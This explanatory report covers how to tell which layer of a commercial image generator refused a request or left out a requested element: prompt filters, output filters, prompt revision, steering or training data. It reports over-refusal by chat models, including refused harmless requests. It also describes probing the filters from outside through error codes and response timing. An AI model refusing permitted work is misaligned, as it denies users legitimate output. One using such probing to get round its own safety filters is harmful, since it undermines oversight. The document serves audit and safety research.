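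An output check in DALL·E 3 could also cause a substitution, which would be hard to guess from outside. When the check's classifier flagged a picture as racy, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the denoising away from such pictures. On one internal benchmark, the improved version of the classifier caught 88.1% of racy pictures and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others.

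### What the chat model's refusals added

According to OpenAI, GPT-4o's chat model can decline to call the image tool. If it does call the tool, classifiers can block the prompt, and after generation other classifiers and a reasoning model can block the picture. OpenAI scored the system with and without the chat model's refusals, both on avoiding unsafe output ("not unsafe") and on not refusing permitted requests ("not over-refuse").

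On thousands of conversations from human red teamers who had tried to get around the safeguards, adding the chat model's refusals to the prompt and output filters lowered unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The chat model therefore added more wrongful refusals than the filters produced without it. A user whose odd but harmless request was refused at that time had good reason to suspect the chat model first.

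That inference depends on the kind of prompt. On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5% for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, but only from 8.8% to 11.6% for erotic content. On prompts meant to reflect real use, wrongful refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%, too few to suggest which layer is the likely cause in any single case.

OpenAI did not switch prompt blocking and output blocking off separately, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the remaining refusals each one caused. It is also not designed to detect substitutions. Under OpenAI's definitions, a market scene without the requested umbrella would presumably count as a success on both scores, because it is neither unsafe nor a refusal.

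The addendum is more useful on artists' styles. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can imitate some artists when a prompt names them, and says it added a safeguard that refuses requests for living artists' styles. If GPT-4o declined such a request, the documented cause was this safeguard rather than a gap in what the model had learned. OpenAI does not specify whether the chat model or a prompt filter refuses the request.

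### Two checks that stop the same pictures

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke violations of its policy, generated pictures from them, then measured which checks would have stopped those pictures. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgments, found violations in 685 of 3,112 pictures, or 22.0%. The prompt check would have caught 529 of the 685, the image check 598, and the two together 658.

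The two checks mostly overlap. Both would have caught 469 pictures, only the prompt check would have caught another 60, and only the image check another 129. If a tester switched off the prompt check, the image check would still withhold 469 of the 529 pictures that the prompt check had stopped. The tester would see little difference and might wrongly conclude that the prompt check did almost nothing.

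The generator drew the 685 pictures, so its weights could produce them. If a user had not received one of these pictures, a runtime check would have been the cause. OpenAI does not report how many of the other 2,427 pictures the checks would have withheld by mistake.

In thinking mode, only 6.7% of pictures (464 of 6,944) were violating. OpenAI attributes the drop to that mode's safety training. But thinking mode also adds reasoning and tools such as web search, and OpenAI did not test it without the safety training. The figures also can't show whether the drop comes from a rewritten request or from a change in the part that generates the image.

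### Results by category for Images 2.5

The Images 2.5 card breaks the results down by type of content. OpenAI tested two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, again with prompts written to provoke violations. These are the results for Sunburst. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked, as a share of all results except safe pictures |
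|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

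Nearly all the restriction that a user would notice on sexual content is blocking. Most hate prompts produce a safe picture, so the checks have much less left to stop. Judging by the last column, the checks seem about equally thorough in both categories, but hate prompts produce a safe picture about eight times as often.

This reading assumes that every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture. The card's column heading, "Unsafe Generation Blocked", suggests the same, but OpenAI defines the column as cases where its moderation blocked the prompt. If a check stopped a prompt before generation, the generator might have drawn something harmless.

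Readers can't tell from a high rate of safe pictures what made them safe. Suppose a hate prompt asks for a particular symbol and the picture lacks it. OpenAI may have filtered the symbol out of the training data, later training may have taught the model to avoid it, a language model may have rewritten the request, or the prompt may have been too indirect for the generator to follow. In each case, the picture would count toward the 87.7% rated safe. A picture that contains the symbol would also count if the context made it acceptable under OpenAI's policy.

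The 89.1% for sexual content also combines the results of three checks. A language model first checks the request, a separate monitor then checks all text and images going into the generator, and the same monitor checks the finished picture. OpenAI doesn't give separate figures for these checks, although outsiders can sometimes tell an early block from a late one by timing the response.

The high block rate also does not prove that the generator can draw sexual content, because the first check may have stopped most of these requests before the generator ran. The unsafe pictures that got through do prove it, but there may have been only one. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts per category, but the percentages for sexual content require at least 193, and 0.52% of 193 is one picture. The percentages for extremism require at least 39 prompts. If there were only 39, finding no unsafe pictures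 would be compatible with a true rate of several percent.

All these figures come from OpenAI, and its automated labels may contain errors. The prompts are adversarial, so the table does not show how often ordinary users are blocked. The figures may also differ between categories simply because some prompts were blunter than others.

Comparing the two products on the same prompts avoids that last problem. For hate prompts, the share of safe pictures rose from 82.7% with Images 2.0 to 87.7% with Sunburst, blocks fell from 16.9% to 11.9%, and unsafe pictures stayed at 0.36%. This is a net shift of about one prompt in twenty from blocked to safe. For sexual content, the share of safe pictures did not change. OpenAI does not explain whether the generator or the checks caused the shift in the hate results.

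Figures from different cards cannot be read as a trend. The Images 2.0 card reports that the model let unsafe pictures through for 0.87% of adversarial prompts, but the Images 2.5 card gives a rate of 1.64% for the same model. OpenAI must have changed the test, the grading or the configuration between the two cards.

### Developers that release their weights

Anyone can run open weights without the developer's filters, so developers who release them have more reason to describe what they did to the model itself. Ideogram reports that it filtered several categories of unsafe content out of the training images, then trained the model further to produce less of it, even when a user explicitly asks for it. The published code also supports a prompt filter and an output filter from another company, Hive, but these work only if the operator sets them up, which Ideogram expects every operator to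 do. Ideogram gives no figures and does not say how it did this further training.

Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, test early, intermediate and final versions of its FLUX.2 models with prompts seeking illegal or non-consensual sexual imagery. The company reports that post-training reduced successful attempts by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. It had already filtered the training data for all these versions, so the result also shows that filtering had not fully removed the models' ability to produce such images.

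The comparison still can't show the effect of data filtering, because Black Forest Labs reports no version trained on unfiltered data. Some of the models also went through distillation, in which a smaller or faster model learns to imitate a larger one, and this may have contributed to the reduction. Labellers recorded whether the model had ignored the prompt, cropped the picture or obscured part of it, but Black Forest Labs did not report the counts, which would have helped to show how the suppression works.

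Disclosures about training data are usually too general to explain a missing umbrella. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a summary required by EU law, covers the newer FLUX 3. It describes a collection of more than a billion images as "safety-filtered" but does not list the concepts that the filters removed. According to the summary, the company also used pictures from FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 as training data. If safety fine-tuning had taught those models to avoid something, their pictures would rarely contain it, and the resulting gap in the training data might lead FLUX 3 to omit it too.

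Bria, which offers image generation to developers, claims that its training data contains no public figures or fictional characters. If that is true, the data is a plausible cause when a cartoon character fails to appear. But Bria also flags prompts that involve intellectual property, so a runtime check could be the cause instead. Stability AI distinguishes the filters in its online service from changes to its models, which include fine-tuning and safety LoRAs. A safety LoRA could cause an omission only if the copy of the model being used includes it.

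Safety settings can also differ between customers, so two customers could get different results from the same model. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explains that Google blocks responses whose scores exceed safety thresholds, and that customers can ask for permission to change those thresholds. The *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for Google's 2025 model, also lists ordinary weaknesses, such as trouble drawing an exact number of objects or following a phrase like "one red hat and a black glass book".

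A safety document may also leave out a check that has a purpose other than safety, as Ideogram's does with its check on prompt format. In *the pormpt "Photo of woman lying om grass" gets blocked*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shivshankar complained that Ideogram 4 had refused this harmless request. Another user replied that such blocks stopped once they structured their prompts, for example as JSON, a standard data format. *Important excerpt about censorship from Ideograms technical blog*, an anonymous post by rStableDiffusion, quotes Ideogram as saying that its software rejects any prompt that does not fit the required JSON format. The post suggests that the software shows the same safety message for badly formatted prompts as for unsafe ones. Neither post proves this, but if it is right, a formatting error caused the block that shivshankar reported.

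## What can be observed from outside a deployed service

Someone who can only send requests to an image generator can examine the picture and any error code or revised prompt the service returns, time the response, and repeat the request. These signals often show whether the service blocked the request before generating an image or blocked the image afterward. They help much less when the service returns an ordinary picture with something missing.

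### Error codes and filter reasons

OpenAI's API returns the code `moderation_blocked` when a safety check stops a request. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, the error may include the stage at which the block occurred. "Input" means the prompt or an uploaded picture triggered it, and "output" means the generated picture or a later check did. "Unknown" covers rare cases where the origin is hard to determine. The error can also include a broad category, such as violence, but it doesn't include classifier scores.

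If the service returned "input" and "violence" for the street market prompt, the word "blood" would be the most likely cause. If it returned "output", the generator had already produced an image, and a filter may have mistaken the juice of the oranges for blood.

Other companies divide their errors differently. Black Forest Labs uses separate statuses for requests flagged before processing and images flagged afterwards. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's image models through Azure, documents a single code for both. Google Cloud separates blocked prompts from blocked images.

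| Service | Block before generation | Block after generation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `moderation_blocked`, stage "input" | `moderation_blocked`, stage "output" |
| Google Cloud | `BlockedReason` in the prompt feedback | Finish reason such as `IMAGE_SAFETY` |
| Microsoft | `content_policy_violation` | `content_policy_violation` |
| Black Forest Labs | "Request Moderated" | "Content Moderated" |

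Google also describes refusals by the model itself. The model usually returns text saying that it can't make the picture, with the finish reason `STOP`, which normally marks a completed answer. A program that reads only the codes could miss the refusal. In *Every image generation prompt to 2.0-flash-exp-image-generation*, Caio_P posted an example from March 2025 in which a Gemini model declined to draw a kettle because someone could scald a person with boiling water. The wording suggests that the language model refused, since a filter would normally return a fixed message. Another user suggested that Caio_P had called the wrong function for image generation, which may have contributed to the problem.

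Google's numeric support codes can conflict with the error messages beside them. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer reports asking for a close-up of "John Smith", a man with short brown hair and a sharp suit. According to the error message, the service had filtered out the generated images, but the code was 29310472, which Google lists for prompts that request a celebrity. The message may have been generic.

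*Vertex edit_image failing with "Responsible AI practices" error message* describes the opposite conflict. The error message attributed the failure to the uploaded picture, but Google lists all four codes that came with it as output codes. Google may run the same image classifiers on uploads and finished pictures, so a code would identify the classifier but not the stage. An example in the documentation for Veo, Google Cloud's video generator, supports this explanation. It pairs a message about an unsuitable input image with 15236754, which Google's image documentation lists as an output code.

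Some errors contain almost no information. *DALL-E API* shows one with a blank message and code, and *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200* reports a request that returned no image even though its status code indicated success. A reason may also be missing because of how the customer configured the service, since Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes filter-code reporting in Imagen as a setting.

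When a service returns no code explaining an omission, the number of results can help identify the cause. Google Cloud explains that if Veo returns fewer videos than requested, an output filter blocked some of them. A developer's post, *API Issue*, reports that OpenAI's image API can also return fewer pictures than requested without giving a reason. If a user asks for six market scenes and receives four, a filter may have withheld the other two while the generator worked normally.

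Billing is a weaker clue. The developer who wrote *Image Generation* believes that OpenAI charges for a request once it reaches the generator, even if a later check blocks the image. If so, a charge would suggest a late block. But no charge would not always suggest an early block on other services, since blocked images were not to be charged for, according to the Imagen message in the John Smith case.

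### Revised prompts

When a chat model calls OpenAI's image generator, the API can return the revised prompt. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A user who wanted the cat to wear the scarf could read the revised prompt to see why the picture would be different.

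If the revised market prompt no longer mentions the umbrella, the reviser most likely caused the omission. If the umbrella is still there, a later step probably removed it. This reasoning is less reliable for generators inside a chat model, which may also use earlier parts of the conversation.

A service may not return the revised prompt. When Microsoft offered DALL·E 3, its example response included the prompt that the system had used. The example in OpenAI's *Create image*, for direct calls to its current generators, has only the picture and a token count. An observer can't tell from such a response whether the service left the prompt alone or rewrote it without returning the new text.

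A revised prompt can also help explain a block. In *Does no one care about these absurd content restriction policies?*, CodeKidz (September 2024) posted an error from DALL·E on Azure, which had blocked a basic stick figure. The error rated the request "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so none of those ratings explains the block. It also included a revised prompt, so the block came after revision. The cause was either a check that the error did not list or a fault.

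Villa and colleagues measured how far revision softened prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted. They used OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate tool that gives a text a score from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a vector and compared its length before and after revision:

change = (‖revised‖ − ‖original‖) / ‖original‖ × 100%

If the length fell from 0.50 to 0.08, for example, the change would be −84%. Villa and colleagues sent 42 adversarial English prompts in three formats, and DALL·E 3 accepted 33. The median change for those 33 was −84%, and the mean was −64%. The mean is closer to zero because revision softened some prompts much less than others, or raised their scores.

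The 33 prompts exclude any that DALL·E 3 rejected, so they don't show how revision affects adversarial prompts in general. Revision also made prompts longer, and harmless added detail may lower a score even when the original request remains. For a single omission, checking whether the revised prompt still mentions the umbrella is more useful than a score.

### Timing DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

Villa and colleagues could use response times to work out where the filters sat in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 because an output filter normally has to wait for a finished picture. OpenAI has since retired both systems. Its *Deprecation Reminder* gave May 12, 2026 as the date for removing them from the API, and Notebookcheck confirms the removal. Remaining access to DALL·E in ChatGPT was due to end on August 30, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*.

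Villa and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 with 25 words and names that it always rejected. They sent each one five times, alternating with comparison requests that the system also rejected, and took the median response time. Alternating the requests kept a temporary slowdown from affecting only one group. DALL·E 2 rejected all 25 within 0.25 seconds, while the comparison requests took longer and varied more. A word list would explain the quick rejections, because checking one takes almost no computation. The slower rejections suggest a second filter, which may have compared the encoded prompt with known sensitive content.

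In a sample of 3,329 requests to DALL·E 3, most rejections came within 5 seconds, but a small group came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a successful picture. An output filter would produce this delay because it checks the picture after it has been generated.

The fastest rejection took 1.07 seconds in about 4,000 requests to DALL·E 3, but under 0.14 seconds in only 274 requests to DALL·E 2. Villa and colleagues suggest that either DALL·E 3 revised the prompt before any filter checked it, or its first filter was much slower than DALL·E 2's. They favour the first explanation because DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and later accepted the same one, which could happen if a language model rewrote it differently each time.

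Villa and colleagues could time revision and image generation separately because ChatGPT's server sent each revised prompt to the user's browser as the language model wrote it. The page did not display this text, but they could record when it ended. For ordinary requests, they used captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Over 362 runs, all but five revisions took less than 4.8 seconds, and every image generation took more. Using that time as the threshold between the two stages gave an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.99.

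Villa and colleagues also collected 40 errors from ChatGPT and compared their timing with the 4.8-second threshold. The "content policy" errors generally came before it, which suggests a text filter. All the rate-limit errors did as well. This is a rough test of the method, since a service has little reason to generate a picture before checking whether the user has sent too many requests. A third kind of error mentioned only "issues" with generation and always came after the threshold. Villa and colleagues attribute it to an output filter.

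This last inference is the least certain. The hidden message that ChatGPT received with these late errors described a failure during generation, so some of them could have been technical faults. The sample is also small. Even if all 40 errors had fit the pattern, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence, and the uncertainty is greater for each kind of error separately.

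The resulting map of DALL·E 3 has four safety layers: a refusal by the language model, a filter on the revised text, a filter on the encoded prompt, and a filter on the picture. Timing supports the general order, but Villa and colleagues took some of the details from earlier research and OpenAI's system cards, so their map is not fully independent of what the company disclosed.

### Ruling out a filter with a counterexample

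Villa and colleagues also tested whether the Moderation API was one of DALL·E's filters. If a service blocks every prompt that a tool flags, no flagged prompt should produce a picture, so in principle a single picture from a flagged prompt is enough to rule the tool out.

They compared the tool's verdicts with DALL·E 3's responses to 3,402 prompts:

| Moderation API | Accepted by DALL·E 3 | Rejected by DALL·E 3 | Share rejected |
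|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 344 | 95% |
| Not flagged | 1,731 | 1,308 | 43% |

DALL·E 3 rejected nearly all the flagged prompts, which could mean that it used the tool or only that both systems were looking for similar content. The 19 flagged prompts that produced pictures are better evidence than the percentages, since they show that a flag did not automatically lead to a block.

Those 19 prompts don't rule out the possibility that DALL·E 3 applied the Moderation API only after revision, when the text was milder. Villa and colleagues therefore checked revised prompts that had produced pictures, and the API flagged 11 of them. They conclude that the API did not appear to influence DALL·E 3's rejections. For DALL·E 2 they had only one counterexample, which is weaker evidence if the service ever failed to apply a filter.

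The test rules out the public tool at its public thresholds, but OpenAI could have used the same classifier with a higher threshold, which would have let these counterexamples pass. An investigator could repeat the test on a current service, because OpenAI still offers a free moderation tool that now accepts images as well as text.

A similar comparison showed that DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 had different safeguards. Of 84 adversarial prompts, DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted, and DALL·E 2 rejected 8 that DALL·E 3 accepted. DALL·E 2 also rejected 23 of 100 revised prompts that DALL·E 3 had already turned into pictures, so prompt revision does not explain the whole difference. This comparison alone doesn't show that the difference arises at the text stage, because each system drew its own pictures and an output filter could have blocked one system's picture but not the other's.

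### Repeating the same request

A word list gives the same result each time, but a language model's wording and a generator's starting noise usually change between requests. If a service sometimes blocks the market prompt within a few seconds and sometimes draws it, the likely cause is a variable step before generation, such as a language model refusing the prompt or revising it differently. If the blocks come late and only on some attempts, an output filter is more likely, because it checks a new picture each time.

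A few repetitions can't establish that a filter is consistent. If a service rejects a prompt 90% of the time, five attempts will all be rejected 59% of the time. That probability drops below 5% only after about 30 attempts.

Results can also change because the company has changed the service. In *dalle3 Image Creation API Error*, a developer reports that the prompt "The lion attacks the rabbit" used to produce pictures with DALL·E 3 but had begun to cause errors. The model's name had stayed the same, so a change in moderation is plausible, but the developer had no way to confirm it. Repeated tests should therefore be close together in time, with the date, model and settings recorded.

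Different products can give different results for the same prompt on the same day. The developer who posted *API Issue* received an "output" block from OpenAI's API, then sent identical text to ChatGPT and got an image. If both products used the same generator, its weights probably did not cause the block. But ChatGPT may have revised the prompt differently or applied different checks.

### Where timing goes wrong

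Response times measured from outside include network delay. On a slow connection, this could hide a quarter-second rejection, but it is less likely to hide the gap between 5 and 12.5 seconds. Some services avoid this problem by reporting their own processing time. In May 2023, a developer asked OpenAI's API for "Pudim de Arroz", Portuguese for rice pudding, and received a generic safety rejection. *Error in Image Generation API* reproduces the response, whose header gives a processing time of 466 milliseconds. That is too short for the system to have generated an image, so a check on the text probably caused the block.

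The 4.8-second threshold is also hard to apply to total response times. It separates revision times from image generation times, but most observers see only the total. If revision took four seconds and a text filter took one more, the rejection would come after five seconds, which is over the threshold even though the generator never ran.

The timing threshold would not apply to current services. OpenAI warns that complex prompts can take up to two minutes, and it lets developers choose among several quality levels. An investigator would need to time successful images at the same size and quality before interpreting how long a block took.

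Repeating a request reduces random variation, but the results can mislead if the service stores earlier rejections. Suppose an output filter withholds the first market picture after 15 seconds, and the service then remembers the prompt. The service could reject the second attempt almost immediately, as it would if a word list had blocked the prompt. Villa and colleagues recommend such a cache as a defence against timing analysis, so the first response may be the most informative.

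One proposed defense is to delay each rejection by a time drawn from the service's record of successful requests. Early and late blocks would then take about as long as a normal picture, so timing would no longer reveal which filter acted. Purely random delays would work less well, because after many attempts the fastest late block would still be slower than the fastest early one.

With streaming, an output filter may not have to wait for the finished result. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that Runway, a video company, designed and tested for its upcoming real-time models. After the input passes a first check, the system shows the video while still generating it and sends frames to a fast classifier. If the classifier finds prohibited content, the system stops the stream. The review takes less than half a second on average, so an output block could come so soon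 after the video begins that an observer judging by timing alone might mistake it for an input block.

The visible frames can correct that mistake because they prove that generation had started. Runway also checks the complete video before the user can download or share it, since a frame that looks harmless alone may be a problem in context. A user could therefore watch a whole video and still be unable to save it.

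Streaming can provide similar evidence for still pictures. OpenAI's API can send up to three partial images while generating the final one. If a recognizable umbrella appears in a partial image before the service blocks the request, the generator's weights can produce umbrellas.

### When an ordinary picture comes back

Suppose the service returns the market scene on time and without an error, but the umbrella is missing even though the revised prompt still contains "a red umbrella". Blocking and rewriting are then unlikely causes. The training data may have lacked umbrellas, or safety fine-tuning may have suppressed them, but an outside observer cannot tell which from the available signals.

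Filtering the training data and later training both act through the generator's weights. The denoiser performs the same calculations over the same number of steps in either case, so the response takes equally long. Neither cause involves a runtime check that could return a code. Repeating the request would give an estimate of how often umbrellas appear, but either cause could reduce that rate to zero or leave it at one picture in fifty.

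Several causes can produce a consistent replacement, such as an awning in every picture when the prompt asks for an umbrella, so the replacement does not identify the layer responsible. Response times may not rule out a runtime method that steers the denoiser away from umbrellas. Steering may add computation, but if the service runs it on every request, prompts with and without umbrellas will take equally long.

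Sending more requests would not identify which layer caused the omission. An outside observer can measure how often a prompt produces each kind of picture, but two generators with different training histories could have nearly the same frequencies for ordinary prompts. Where the frequencies differ, the observer needs a reference model with a known history to determine which cause the difference supports. One clear umbrella among hundreds of pictures would show that the generator can sometimes draw umbrellas, but that ability might come from a few photographs that the data filter missed or from knowledge that fine-tuning did not fully suppress.

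## Experiments that change one component and keep the rest

An investigator who can run the parts of an image generator separately can change one part and see whether the missing element comes back. They keep the prompt, the weights and the seed (the number that determines the starting noise) the same. With the same seed and settings, the system should produce the same picture twice, so any difference comes from the changed part.

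Suppose a service rewrites the street market prompt and returns a scene with no umbrella. The investigator then gives the same generator the original prompt. If umbrellas now appear regularly, the rewriting caused the omission in that system. If they are still missing, another layer may be responsible, or two layers may each suppress umbrellas, much as the prompt and image checks in Images 2.0 mostly overlapped.

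One pair of pictures is not enough when the change affects the text, because a new prompt turns the same noise into a different picture and the umbrella could vanish by chance. Suppose the investigator uses 100 seeds. Both prompts produce an umbrella for 40 seeds, neither does for 30, only the original prompt does for 28, and only the revised one does for 2. McNemar's test ignores the 70 pairs that agree and checks whether the others lean in one direction:

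(|28 − 2| − 1)² / (28 + 2) = 20.8

If revision made no difference, a value this large would occur about once in 200,000 experiments.

A swap test also relies on the component behaving the same in its new setting. A reviser's prompts may fit one generator's text limit but exceed another's, and the second generator might then omit the umbrella for that reason alone. A control can catch some of these failures. If the second generator can't draw an umbrella even from the prompt "a red umbrella", its market scenes aren't evidence of what the reviser did.

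### Pictures before and after an output filter

Experiments on an output filter rely least on this assumption, because the filter acts only on finished pictures. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes trying to get a picture of dolphins from Stable Diffusion and getting a black square. The filter had replaced the picture with black pixels and set a flag to record the block.

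The filter uses CLIP to convert the picture into a vector v and compares it with 17 stored vectors, each of which represents an unwanted concept. It computes a score for each stored vector cᵢ:

scoreᵢ = cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, tᵢ is the threshold for that concept, and a is normally zero. If any score is above zero, the filter blocks the picture. The code that Boykis reproduces also checks a second set of "special care" vectors. A match with one of these doesn't block the picture by itself, but it raises a to 0.01, which makes the other thresholds stricter. With a threshold of 0.200, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 would normally pass, but a special-care match would raise its score to 0.005 and the filter would block it.

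Boykis could not tell which concept her dolphin picture resembled, because the code contains the vectors but not the words they represent. She reports that other researchers inferred the likely words from the vectors, and that these were sexual. The dolphin picture was presumably a false positive. Schramowski and colleagues chose not to use this filter to score their experiments because it produced too many false positives.

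A developer who logs each picture before the filter acts can compare it with what the user received. If the logged picture of a market includes the umbrella and the user's version doesn't, the filter caused the omission. The filter evaluates the whole picture and returns it either unchanged or black, so it can't be the cause when only the umbrella is missing.

### Switching steering on and off

Safe Latent Diffusion acts earlier, by subtracting a term γ from the guidance formula while the picture forms. It sets the strength of γ separately for each number in the latent by comparing the prediction for the prompt with the prediction for S, the list of unwanted concepts. The strength is zero where the prompt's prediction is higher by at least a threshold λ. Elsewhere, it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a cap of 1. A larger λ therefore steers more of the picture.

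Schramowski and colleagues defined four settings. The weakest sets λ to 0 and starts steering after 15 steps, while the strongest sets λ to 1 and starts immediately. All but the weakest add momentum, which strengthens the steering wherever its direction stays the same.

The comparison of settings used 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion and that seemed likely to produce inappropriate pictures. The model generated ten pictures per prompt, with and without steering, and a picture counted as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. The table gives the share of pictures flagged, for all prompts and for the sexual category alone.

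| Steering | Version 1.4, all | Version 1.4, sexual | Version 2.0, all | Version 2.0, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 39% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| Weak | 29% | 23% | 28% | 18% |
| Medium | 19% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| Strong | 13% | 9% | 13% | 8% |
| Maximum | 9% | 6% | 10% | 5% |

Within each column only the steering changes, so the steering caused the drop. The remaining 9% for version 1.4 may be mostly classifier errors, since Schramowski and colleagues put the false positive rate at about 9% too. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 9% of harmless pictures and missed no harmful ones, the true rate without steering was about 33%. These results date from 2022 and concern early open models, so the percentages don't apply to current services.

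The comparison also provides evidence about the weights. Schramowski and colleagues point out that the method works only if the denoiser has learned something about the concepts in S. If an operator had added "umbrella" to S and umbrellas came back when the steering was switched off, the training data could not have caused the omission, because a model that had never learned umbrellas would draw none with steering on or off.

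### Giving original and revised prompts to the same generator

The most detailed experiment that swaps the prompt-revision step concerns cultural stereotypes. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether stereotyped pictures come from the image model or from the language model that rewrites the prompt. Earlier audits had looked only at the final pictures, so they could not tell these two sources apart.

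The researchers wrote 280 English prompts for everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 prompts in each of 14 topics. They then translated the prompts and added a place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They used 31 pairings of language and place across 15 languages, which gave 8,960 prompts including the English originals. They sent every prompt to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They had planned to include xAI's system, but it had stopped returning revised prompts.

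One measure is the distance between the revised versions of a prompt with and without a place name, calculated as 1 minus the cosine between their vectors. Averaged over prompts, the distance was smallest for the United States, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and reached 0.47 for Finnish prompts about Finland in DALL·E 3. A larger distance is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland may well need a different description.

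Another measure is whether the reviser adds the same few words whatever the topic. After revision, 77% to 96% of Swiss and Nordic prompts contained at least one of the ten most characteristic added words, such as "snow" or "chalet".

The pictures tended to follow the text, but that correlation doesn't establish the cause, because an image model might add snow to a picture of Finland without being told. Urman and colleagues therefore gave original and revised prompts to two open models that have no reviser, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev. They used the prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with revisions from GPT-Image's reviser, and kept all generation settings the same. Any stereotype that the image model adds by itself should then appear with both versions of the prompt.

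A vision-language model described each picture, and Urman and colleagues measured the distance between each description and the description of the picture generated from the same prompt without a place. The table shows the median distances.

| Place | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised | Flux, original | Flux, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.601 | 0.647 | 0.529 | 0.627 |
| United Kingdom | 0.647 | 0.708 | 0.588 | 0.698 |
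| Australia | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.583 | 0.660 |
| India | 0.775 | 0.780 | 0.692 | 0.743 |

The distance rose in all eight comparisons, and every increase was statistically significant except the one for SDXL's images of India. SDXL already drew India in a distinctive way when given the original prompts, so revising them could add less.

The score for repeated vocabulary also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. In the main text, Urman and colleagues define the score as the average of two fractions, which can't exceed 1, but Flux's revised British pictures score 1.29, so the reported values are on a different scale. An appendix describes the score as a sum, which would explain the value above 1 and would not affect the direction of the change.

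Individual words are easier to interpret. Among descriptions of Flux's British pictures, the share containing "union", as in Union Jack, rose from 11.7% to 40.1% with the revised text, and the share containing "rain" rose from zero to 8.8%. The same model drew both sets, so the revised text must have caused most of the increase in flags and rain.

### What the method can show about omissions

Urman and colleagues list 13 words that became significantly more common in each model's pictures and only three that became significantly rarer. The clearest loss was "doorway" in SDXL's Indian pictures, which fell from 19.7% to 5.9% of descriptions. The researchers suggest that the reviser replaced ordinary details with culturally specific ones. The doorways were probably incidental, so their loss is a change in what the model adds by default, not an omission of something the user requested.

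The vocabulary measure would also fail to detect an omission in the text, such as a revised prompt that dropped "umbrella", because it counts only words that the reviser inserted. To study omissions, an investigator would have to list the requested elements, check whether each one is still in the revised prompt, and then look for it in the pictures.

The swap would still work with an open model. If that model draws the umbrella from the original prompt but omits it with the revised one, the revised text is enough to cause the omission in that model. The commercial generator has different weights, though, so it might have omitted the umbrella with the original prompt too. If the open model draws umbrellas from both prompts while the service never does, the cause is more likely to be in the service's own generator or the checks around it. Tests on the open model cannot separate the effects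 of data filtering from those of later training in the service's generator.

GPT-Image would allow a closer test because developers can choose the language model that revises the prompt, so an investigator could switch revisers and keep OpenAI's generator. Urman and colleagues used only one reviser, gpt-5.4-nano, so their causal result applies to that model's revisions. DALL·E 3 and Imagen may revise prompts differently.

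The main swap was also limited to English, since the language of a prompt can itself change the picture. Urman and colleagues partly addressed this with a test on Switzerland, comparing pictures from German, French or Italian prompts, from the same prompts in English with "in Switzerland" added, and from revised versions of those English prompts. Revising the English prompts introduced recognizably Swiss or Alpine words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen", while changing the language introduced unrelated ones such as "billboard".

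The distances in this test are harder to interpret because any added detail increases them, whether or not it is Swiss. After revision, the median distance from the unrevised English baseline was 0.78 in SDXL and 0.69 in Flux, but plain prompts about India had already reached similar values in the main test.

### Refusals by language and topic

Some prompts produced no picture to compare. Urman and colleagues retried each refused request up to five times. Imagen eventually drew a picture for every prompt, and GPT-Image did so for all but 105 of the 8,960. GPT-Image mostly refused prompts about policing and crime, immigration, and politics, but no more than 20% of the prompts on any of these topics.

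DALL·E 3's refusals were almost all political, and their frequency depended heavily on the language and place:

| Political prompts in DALL·E 3 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese, about China | 72% |
| Traditional Chinese, about Taiwan | 66% |
| Ukrainian, about Ukraine | 52% |
| Russian, about Russia | 50% |
| English, about the four English-speaking contexts | Under 17% |

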